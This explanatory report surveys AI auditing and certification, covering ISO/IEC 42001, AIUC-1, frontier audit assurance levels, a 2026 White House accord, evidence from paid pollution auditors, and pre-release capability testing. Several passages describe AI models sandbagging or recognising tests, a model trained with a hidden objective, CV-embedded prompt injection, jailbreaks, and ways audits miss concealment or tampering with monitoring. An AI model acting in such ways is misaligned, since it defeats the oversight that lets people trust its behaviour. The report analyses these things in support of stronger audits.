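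ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, setting out what certifiers of AI management systems must do beyond the general rules for management-system certifiers (ISO, 2025). Accreditation bodies can use it as a checklist for assessing certifiers. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links the need for specific competence criteria to how new the market is. The AWS certificate and the one Anthropic announced in January 2025 both predate these rules, so a buyer looking at an early certificate could ask whether the certifier has since been assessed against them.

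ISO's final draft (2025) requires the audit team to understand the client's AI techniques, such as image recognition, and its line of business, such as health care, although no single auditor has to know everything. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not do their internal audits, even under another name. During an audit, it may point out room for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution.

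A certifier must also have insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. Under the draft, this is not product liability cover, so if the recruitment agent wrongly rejected a thousand applicants, the certifier's cover would not be meant to compensate them.

The draft's annex bases audit time on the number of people involved in the client's AI work, then adjusts for other factors. Headcount is a reasonable guide to how many procedures and records there are to inspect, but a poor one to how much damage a model could do, since a small team can build a powerful agent on a rented model. The adjustments would have to account for that potential damage.

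### A certified process and an untested model

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company manages its AI risks in an organised way, but it provides little information about how a given model behaves. Anthropic (2025) described its certificate as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. A customer could not tell from this how often one of Anthropic's models gives a dangerous answer.

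The software firm might likewise discover that the recruitment agent ranks older applicants lower, record the problem, put someone in charge of it and schedule a fix. An auditor could find that the management system had worked as intended, even though the agent kept ranking older applicants lower until the fix arrived. A competitor with a fairer agent could fail the same audit if it had no test records.

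For the same reason, a new model does not automatically end the certificate. The laboratory might replace the model under the recruitment agent two weeks after the Stage 2 audit. If the software firm handles the change through its certified procedure, the certificate stays valid, and the next scheduled outside visit may be almost a year away. The model can change several times during the certificate's three years. This is consistent with what the certificate covers, but a buyer would be wrong to read it as approval of the current product.

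A certifier can combine company and product checks. ISO's draft allows a product certification scheme to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid duplicate tests, but the scheme would still need its own requirements for the product.

No one has yet shown that certification leads to fewer harmful failures. Passing a surveillance audit shows only that a company still meets the standard. The standard is about three years old, and AWS, which calls itself the first major cloud provider with an accredited certificate, has been certified for two years. A convincing study would compare incidents at certified companies with those at similar uncertified ones, and would have to account for the fact that careful companies are probably keener to apply.

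The certificate is still of some use to a buyer who has no time to inspect every supplier. A firm that has never tested its hiring tool for bias, or cannot say who approved the last release, should have trouble passing Stage 2.

### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

AIUC-1 is a private standard that applies to individual AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. The standard's requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

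AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, includes the version of the standard released that month. A certified company must restrict what its agent can do with software tools. At least every three months, outside experts must test whether the agent takes unauthorised actions, reaches restricted information or makes decisions beyond its intended scope. Tests for harmful answers and for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) must also take place at least every three months.

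AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The company would show an auditor the settings that limit the agent to approved tools, any limits on transactions and the log of past tool calls. A tester would then try to make the agent break those limits. To test the recruitment agent, someone might hide an instruction in a CV to move the applicant to the top of the list. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could check that the firm has a procedure for such tests, but would not normally run the tests.

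Schellman, the first audit firm authorised to carry out AIUC-1 assessments, says in *What is AIUC-1* (2026) that an assessment usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's controls, helps to close them and then tests the agent in production. An accredited auditor examines the evidence, and AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. Under the ISO draft, a certifier could not help a client fix its management system and then certify that system.

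AIUC also accredits the auditors itself, whereas outside bodies accredit ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser considers AIUC's combination of these roles with its insurance business the most consequential question about the scheme. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear the losses if they certified bad agents.

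Zeltser also finds weaknesses in the standard's content. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products count as agents and which tools and data flows the audit covers. Some safety and society controls can be met with documents alone. To meet the requirement on catastrophic misuse, for instance, a vendor must "implement or document guardrails" against help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions the audit covered and to request the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

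Schellman presents the two standards as complementary, with ISO/IEC 42001 for the organisation and AIUC-1 for a specific use. For an employer choosing a recruitment agent, the AIUC-1 tests are more informative than ISO/IEC 42001, as long as the testers used the configuration the employer will run. AIUC warns that a supplier's certificate cannot show that a customer has set up the system properly. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance, which makes its warning more persuasive.

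### Frontier AI auditing and its four levels

A customer can learn little from either certificate about what happens inside the laboratory that trained the underlying model. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed audits of those laboratories. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can be misleading about the rest. An auditor might find a public chatbot well protected and never see an internal research model with wider permissions. The company might loosen a safety filter after the audit. The company might also secure the service that customers use but leave the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, exposed to a thief, who could then run the model without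 any of its safeguards.

The table compares their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are loose estimates, to which Brundage and colleagues attach very high uncertainty.

| Level | Access | Duration | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Several model versions through a programming interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that only skilled testing draws out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
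| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; safety documents; incident history; staff interviews | Several months at least | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
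| AAL-3, high assurance | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

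At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor would be trusting the company to have supplied the right model and described it truthfully. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests, check that the audited model is the one customers use, and confirm from internal records that the company followed its release procedure. At AAL-4, the auditor would assume that a well-resourced company was trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think such audits might one day be used to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

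"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for all frontier AI because it matches the best current practice. Auditors have already run early pilots, and even a short outside test adds evidence to a company's self-assessment. In some other fields, such a limited exercise would not count as an audit.

For the most advanced developers, they recommend AAL-2 as the next goal. At this level the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and also looks at the company's wider practices, which matter more as the possible harm grows. In January they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026 if there was investment in common methods and in protecting companies' secrets. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. Neither was a practical next step, because nobody could yet perform audits at those levels.

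This order is practical, but a company with something to hide could pass an AAL-1 audit. If lawmakers made AAL-1 the minimum and never raised it, the public might trust the result far more than it deserves. Cost is unlikely to keep leading laboratories at the lowest level, because even several million dollars a year is small compared with their spending on computing. Qualified auditors and secure ways to give them access are probably scarcer than money.

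The levels also rest on expert judgement, informed by practice in fields such as finance and arms control. Nobody knows what share of real problems an AAL-2 audit would find. Some co-authors, including two at AIUC, work for organisations that could sell audits or related services, though listed authors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (SpaceX's AI business) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluation and independent board-level scrutiny. President Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

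The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026, it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

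The controls concern the alignment of models in critical areas. One aim is to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

These commitments leave the most important terms of an audit open. They set no qualifications for the auditor, which could be an accounting firm, an ISO certifier or a specialist in testing models. They also don't define "model safety", so either three weeks of tests on one public model or a long examination of everything the company runs would fit the wording. Stan points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. They attach no penalty to a bad result, although the accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

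The order of the deadlines creates another difficulty, because each company must hire its auditor a month before its internal minimum standards have to exist. The auditor may start work without definite criteria and later receive criteria that the client wrote. A company could avoid this by agreeing on the criteria with its auditor in the contract and by publishing the audit's scope and target AAL.

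### What a buyer or lawmaker has to specify

A certificate's scope should depend on the decision it is meant to support. An employer buying the recruitment agent needs a certificate that names the agent, the model version, the tools it can use and the databases it can access. A lawmaker worried about stolen model weights or dangerous internal systems needs an audit of the whole laboratory, because a certificate for one product would not cover those risks.

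The less non-public information auditors can see, the more they have to take on trust. Companies have legitimate secrets to protect, but auditors can work on the company's premises, use monitored computers and sign confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. A law could require companies to give access, but a single employer rarely has the bargaining power to demand it and has to rely on the access the certifier obtained.

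How often an auditor should return depends on how quickly the subject changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and reviewing new releases and serious incidents as they happen. They want automatic monitoring for things that can change daily, such as a system's settings. ISO/IEC 42001's annual visits suit the parts that change slowly, and AIUC-1's quarterly tests come closer to matching how quickly agents change. Neither schedule would catch a new tool that a vendor connects for a few days between checks.

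How much of an audit to publish depends partly on who needs to act on the results. Microsoft lets customers read its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and audit report through an online portal. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report of a frontier audit to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, with a redacted version or summary for everyone else. Even a short summary should state what the auditor examined, what was left out and why, and how much confidence the conclusion deserves. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether a good result came from a narrow audit or a broad one.

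The hardest part of writing a certificate's terms is specifying when it stops being valid. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or be downgraded automatically when those conditions change. In aviation, an organisation must similarly seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements. But AI companies change their products much more often, and there is no agreement on how large a change must be to affect a certificate.

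When a vendor updates its agent, AIUC suggests repeating only the checks that the change affects, provided that the vendor can show the rest is unaffected. If every update voided the certificate, a vendor that updates its agent weekly would almost never have a valid one. AIUC's list of material changes includes a new model or provider, different instructions to the model, new tools or permissions, and a new group of customers.

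A new model in the recruitment agent should trigger new tests of the agent's rankings and actions, but the firm's policy on storing applicants' data might not need another review. Giving the agent permission to delete personnel records should also trigger new tests, even if the model stays the same. The employer's contract could require the software firm to report such changes and could treat the certificate as suspended until the new results arrive. The firm would need the laboratory to promise to tell it about model changes, because it cannot report changes it does not know about.

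## Evidence on whether auditors paid by the audited tell the truth

The company that wants a certificate usually picks and pays the auditor, so a certificate can be wrong even when it names the right model version and tools. An auditor known to be strict may lose clients to a more lenient one. Price competition adds to the problem, because a client that expects to pass anyway has little reason to pay for thorough tests.

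Most of the outside checks described so far have this conflict of interest. Employers in New York City hire their own bias auditors, companies choose their own ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, and Article 43 of the AI Act generally lets a provider choose any notified body. The companies that signed the White House accord will also hire their own auditors. The best evidence on how much this conflict distorts audit results comes from factories in western India.

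### The experiment in Gujarat

The High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat created a third-party audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing to control industrial pollution. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

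Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions, most of them textile factories. They left 240 plants under the existing rules and randomly chose 233 for a reformed scheme, which ran through 2009 and 2010:

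- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), so no money came directly from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

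Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of the plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors, and found that 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The readings for particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys) suggest that auditors were making numbers up. Auditors reported 93 per cent of plants under the limit, including 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it, while the colleges found 59 per cent over the limit and only 19 per cent in that band.

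Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the full set of measurements.

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent, to about one reading in twenty. Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year, and they reported more honestly at the reformed plants. The improvement therefore probably did not come from better auditors joining the new scheme.

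The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure based on how widely readings vary. One common measure of water pollution fell by half, from about 300 to 150 milligrams per litre, according to the team's report to a funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to fear from an honest audit because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the legal limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

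Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they cannot separate the effects of the parts. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered by itself, although every reformed plant's auditor became eligible for it at the same time. They also explain why each part would probably fail alone. Without rechecks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would keep winning business even with rechecks. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee was too low could not afford to do the measurements.

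### Twice as many inspections

The team ran a second experiment at the same time, with about 960 plants. Retired staff of the regulator carried out extra government inspections at a randomly chosen half of the plants, which raised the average from 1.39 to 3.14 inspections a year.

Duflo and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that the regulator issued these plants more than twice as many citations and nearly twice as many closure warnings. But it imposed hardly any more of the penalties that cost plants money, such as cutting off their electricity or water. The estimated fall in pollution was about half of what the audit reforms achieved and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

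The final analysis, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), attributes the weak effect to poor targeting. The extra inspections went to random plants and found few extreme violators, for whom the threat of a penalty was real. Inspections that the regulator targeted itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This somewhat complicates the obvious reading that inspection does little unless a bad result leads to a credible penalty.

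Both points apply to AI. A lawmaker who doubles the number of audits should expect little change if a failed audit leads only to a letter. An authority with few inspectors should send most of them where incident reports or complaints suggest trouble. It should also keep some visits random, to find problems at companies that nobody has complained about.

### The allegations against Delve

The conflict of interest has caused a dispute in the software industry. Many businesses ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls over security and related matters. Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sells software that automates much of the preparation for these reports.

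In March 2026 an anonymous former client accused Delve of fraud. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), published in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, summarises the accusations that Delve generated fake compliance reports and that its "US-based auditors" were shells for dubious foreign certification mills. The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights reports that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports the accusers examined were nearly identical, including the grammatical errors, with only the company name and logo changed. Some drafts allegedly contained the auditor's conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence.

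Delve's founders deny this and call the posts a "coordinated smear campaign". According to Inc., the company attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. The site Infinity Compliance reports that Delve also says it has never signed an audit report, because independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final result. Templates could explain much of the repeated text, since SOC 2 reports describe similar controls at similar companies, but they would not explain conclusions that an auditor wrote before seeing any evidence.

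The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and several clients said they were moving to competitors. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news digest, reports that Delve said it was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offered clients free new audits. One founder admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve has therefore conceded that some of the auditors were not good enough, but none of this proves fabrication.

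TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had handled the security certifications of Context AI, a company that trains AI agents and whose breach led to another at the hosting company Vercel. The breach at Context AI does not by itself show that its certifications were dishonest, because hackers can also break into a company with an honest report. A faculty member quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that the stronger type of SOC 2 report covers only specific controls over a limited period.

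The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, sets the SOC 2 rules and has its members review each other's work. The security company Lema AI reports that the institute promised to act against members found to have broken professional standards, worked without a licence or not enrolled in peer review. Lema AI also notes that a new audit firm can sell reports before anyone has reviewed its work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance for reviewers as firms take on more SOC 2 reports.

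The same gap could soon matter for AI agents. The AICPA and AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard, are piloting a certification for AI systems and agents. A full launch is expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Early customers will rely on auditors with almost no record in this kind of work.

### Breast implants, aircraft and factories

The AI Act takes its notified bodies from European product law, where they have a mixed record. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and some 300,000 women worldwide received its implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system. According to the Court of Justice of the EU in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV made eight visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced. It never examined the implants or PIP's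 business records, which could have shown what silicone PIP was buying. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

The court held that the law at the time gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices. The EU's later medical device rules require an unannounced audit at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act has no such rule for a notified body's periodic audits.

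The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX is a closer parallel to AI laboratories that test their own models. The US aviation regulator let employees on Boeing's payroll approve parts of the aircraft's design on its behalf. Faulty flight-control software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In its 2020 final report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that some of these employees had known of safety problems and not told the regulator. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure.

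Evidence from credit ratings suggests that the size of the client affects the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. A small AI auditor with one frontier laboratory as its main client would be in a particularly weak position.

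Certification can help even when the client pays. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared more than 3,000 large American sources of air pollution. Those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, cut their emissions more than those that weren't, after adjustment for past emissions and past compliance with the law. The study was not an experiment, so part of the difference may exist because more careful companies were more likely to seek certification. ISO 14001 is probably the best precedent for ISO/IEC 42001, because it too covers a management system. But these factories also had to obey clean air laws, and researchers could compare their emissions, whereas no equivalent figure exists for the harm an AI company causes.

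### Which AI findings someone can recheck

The Gujarat rechecks worked because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method. If the auditor's readings were consistently lower, the auditor had probably skipped the work or been dishonest. Only some findings about AI can be rechecked in a similar way.

| The auditor's finding | A possible recheck | What a different result would suggest |
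|---|---|---|
| The software firm tested its last three releases for bias | Read the dated test records and interview the testers | The auditor skipped the work or lied |
| The recruitment agent selects men and women at similar rates | Run the same version on the same CVs | Careless or dishonest testing, after allowing for random variation |
| Testers could not make the agent exceed its permissions | Try a new set of attacks | Dishonesty, or simply a better attacker |
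| The laboratory's model cannot give serious help with a novel cyberattack | Have a second expert team try to draw out the ability | Little about honesty, since the second team may have had more skill or time |

The Gujarat evidence therefore transfers well to certificates for hiring tools and company procedures. For dangerous capabilities, its warning about incentives applies much better than its remedy. An auditor who wants to please a laboratory can stop testing a week early instead of inventing a reading, and nobody could easily distinguish this from an honest failure to find anything.

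Rechecks in Gujarat were also cheaper, at about $180 per plant per year, according to Duflo and colleagues. An audit at even the lowest AI Assurance Level costs far more, so repeating a fifth of such audits in full would be expensive.

A cheaper option is to inspect the auditor's working papers, as the US regulator of company auditors already does in finance. Journal of Accountancy reports that the regulator found significantly fewer audit opinions without enough evidence in its 2025 inspections than in 2024, though the inspections may not have caused the drop. An auditor of an AI model could keep its prompts, the model's answers and the exact model version, and a second team could rerun a random sample. This would catch invented results and conclusions written in advance, but not a test that was too weak.

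Planting a known flaw would test the auditor's skill as well. Duflo and colleagues discuss a theoretical version in which an owner slips $20 into a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. They thought this might be impractical for pollution, because the regulator would have to ask plants to pollute more. Planting a flaw in an AI model is much easier. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

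A regulator could occasionally give auditors a model with a planted flaw, without telling them which model it was. An auditor who missed an obvious flaw would have to explain why. Passing this test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because accidental flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

### Changing who chooses, pays and punishes the auditor

Random assignment needs enough competent auditors who can do the same job. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second, all using standard procedures. Few organisations can test whether a frontier model would help someone make biological weapons, and one that can may know little about cyberattacks, so a random draw could easily pick an auditor without the right expertise. A regulator could instead choose from a short list of qualified auditors, which would still stop a laboratory from dismissing an auditor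 for being strict. Random assignment looks feasible for bias audits and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, where there are many more clients and certifiers.

Pooled fees are easier to copy. A government could charge AI companies a levy and use it to pay auditors at a rate that covers proper testing, which in Gujarat was nearly twice the usual price. However, companies could still reward or punish auditors through early access to models, help from technical staff and other paid work. The law would have to give the assigned auditor a right of access and limit what else it could sell to the company it audits.

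Rechecks are worth requiring wherever a second team can repeat the work. They matter most for new audit firms, which have no reputation to lose. The companies in the White House accord could provide for rechecks without a new law if their first contracts required the auditor to keep a complete file and allowed another auditor to rerun part of the audit.

Auditor liability is the least promising of the four for rare or hidden harms. Bloomberg Government's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* (2026) reports that the accounting firm Deloitte agreed to pay $34 million to shareholders of the energy company Scana, after a six-year court fight over Deloitte's audits connected with an abandoned nuclear project. This was one of the largest settlements of its kind in a decade, and such cases are usually hard to bring. Many applicants rejected by a biased agent, unlike investors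 who have lost money, would not know they had been harmed. A catastrophe could also cost far more than any auditor could pay.

The threat of a lawsuit could work better for frequent, visible losses, such as an agent issuing wrong refunds, where an insurer can also price the risk. When harm takes years to appear, the lawsuit comes late. TÜV Rheinland first certified PIP in 1997, and a Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent in 2021.

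## Testing what a model can do before release

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an association of leading AI companies, describes what developers usually test for before release: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it.

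### From a feared harm to a release decision

The developer starts with threat modelling, which means describing how the harm could happen. For cybersecurity, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) suggests starting from the most severe outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and studying precedents such as NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. The team then writes down which tools, skills and resources the attack would require and who the attacker might be. The assumed attacker affects every later step, because a model that adds nothing to what a state's hackers can already do might still let a beginner shut down a hospital.

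Next the developer sets a capability threshold. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to its safety report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, it traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the first CBRN level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase the expected harm on a severe scale.

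Nobody can directly test whether a model would help people build a weapon, because that would mean letting them build one. The developer needs tasks that stand in for the harm, and the Frontier Model Forum describes three common approaches. The cheapest is to compare the new model with an older one already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer can usually stop testing.

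If the new model is stronger, testers can look for a "bottleneck", a skill whose absence keeps most people from causing the harm. For example, experts might decide that novices fail mainly because they lack laboratory technique. Testers would then check whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. This approach fails if the experts picked the wrong bottleneck. The most expensive approach avoids that problem by simulating a large part of the attack from start to finish.

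A tester who does little elicitation, such as asking each question once, will probably underestimate the model, because attackers may spend months looking for the best prompts and tools. Scores can also be too low because the model refused to answer or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging), or too high because the test questions were in its training data. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking for all of these problems, varying the prompts and repeating the runs. A benchmark may also reveal little about an early version of a model that has not finished training.

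The developer then compares the results with the threshold. This takes judgement, because the developer has to draw a conclusion about a real attack from scores on substitute tasks. Google DeepMind (2025) starts with "early-warning evaluations", then does a broader analysis that ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

Finally, the developer decides what to do with the model. Some company frameworks list the safeguards required at each threshold, while others call for a second assessment with the safeguards in place. The company can release the model with filters, restrict it to certain users, delay it or stop its development. The model may also need better protection against theft. A developer that plans to publish the model's weights must be especially careful, because it cannot take them back.

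### Four kinds of test

| Kind of test | What testers do | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score the answers by software | Comparing models quickly and cheaply | A model can know the answers without being much help in practice; strong models eventually all score near the top |
| Expert red-teaming | Have specialists question the model freely, looking for dangerous help | Finding problems that no fixed question anticipated | Results depend on the specialists' skill and time, and are hard to repeat |
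| Agentic task | Give the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a simulated network | Measuring what the model can do by itself over many steps | The simulation may be easier or harder than a real target |
| Uplift trial | Compare people who have the model with people who do not, on the same task | Measuring how much the model adds to what people can do | Slow and expensive, and often too small for a precise answer |

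Developers usually combine several kinds of test. Anthropic (2025) and the security firm Pattern Labs tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on agentic tasks that ranged from single hacking puzzles to simulated computer networks. Opus 4 was noticeably better than earlier models at changing its approach when an attack failed and at completing attacks with many steps. A benchmark of separate questions would probably not have shown either improvement.

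Fixed questions can still be demanding. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested an OpenAI model before its release with questions that ranged from general biology to practical troubleshooting with agents that could be made into weapons. It concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan something sophisticated remained a critical concern. SecureBio had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get around the safeguards, and it counted that uncertainty against the model. A threshold written for novices does not cover the experts SecureBio was concerned about, who might also misuse a model.

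Most biology thresholds concern how much difference a model makes to a person, and only an uplift trial measures that. A model might answer every question on a virology exam but add very little for a user who could have found the same answers online. Another might score modestly but help a great deal, for example by spotting why an experiment keeps failing.

### Thresholds that a company cannot rule out

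Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the company's May 2025 report on the model's tests, describes an uplift trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use only the internet, while another group could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The control group's plans scored 25 per cent on average and the Opus 4 group's scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as high.

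Anthropic had estimated beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. The result was below both figures, but not by enough to be reassuring, because each group's average had a margin of 13 percentage points. If the control group's true average were 12 per cent, the ratio would be above 5, and if it were 38 per cent, the ratio would be about 1.7.

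Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stronger protection, so it adopted a set of measures called AI Safety Level 3 (Anthropic, 2025). These included safeguards narrowly aimed at stopping the model from helping with certain weapons-related tasks.

OpenAI made a similar choice for ChatGPT agent, applying its safeguards for "High" biological capability as a precaution. It defines High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. In May 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in both biology and cybersecurity, a first for its Instant series, so an everyday model now needed safeguards designed for the most advanced ones.

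Treating each new model as having crossed a threshold is a sensible precaution when the safeguards already exist and the harm could be catastrophic. One drawback is that legitimate biologists may have their requests refused. The precaution also changes the purpose of evaluation, because another test of the dangerous ability affects the company's decision less, and most of the risk depends on whether the safeguards work.

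### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how large an evaluation of a single model has become. It runs to more than 90 pages and covers CBRN weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For CBRN weapons and cybersecurity, Google describes the threat, assesses the model against a Critical Capability Level, and reports on independent outside testing before drawing a conclusion. The report also discusses elicitation separately. For CBRN weapons, Google adds fixed-question tests and considers whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed.

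The Argon evaluation also checked "tracked capability levels" for CBRN weapons and for loss of control. Google DeepMind added this newer type of threshold in certain areas in April 2026. One such level, in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to act unnoticed and understand its own circumstances.

Google tested the safeguards separately from the model's abilities. For cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm, it tested both what the safeguards covered and how well they withstood jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. A company that relies on safeguards to make a capable model acceptable needs both results, because a filter that covers every dangerous topic is of little use if a simple jailbreak defeats it.

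Google was automating some parts of AI research but found no significant end-to-end acceleration. According to the company, about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026).

Google released Argon in two steps. On 30 September, it withheld the model from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The first users were vetted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, who got the model without its usual guardrails (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026). Google said that Argon had already found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide.

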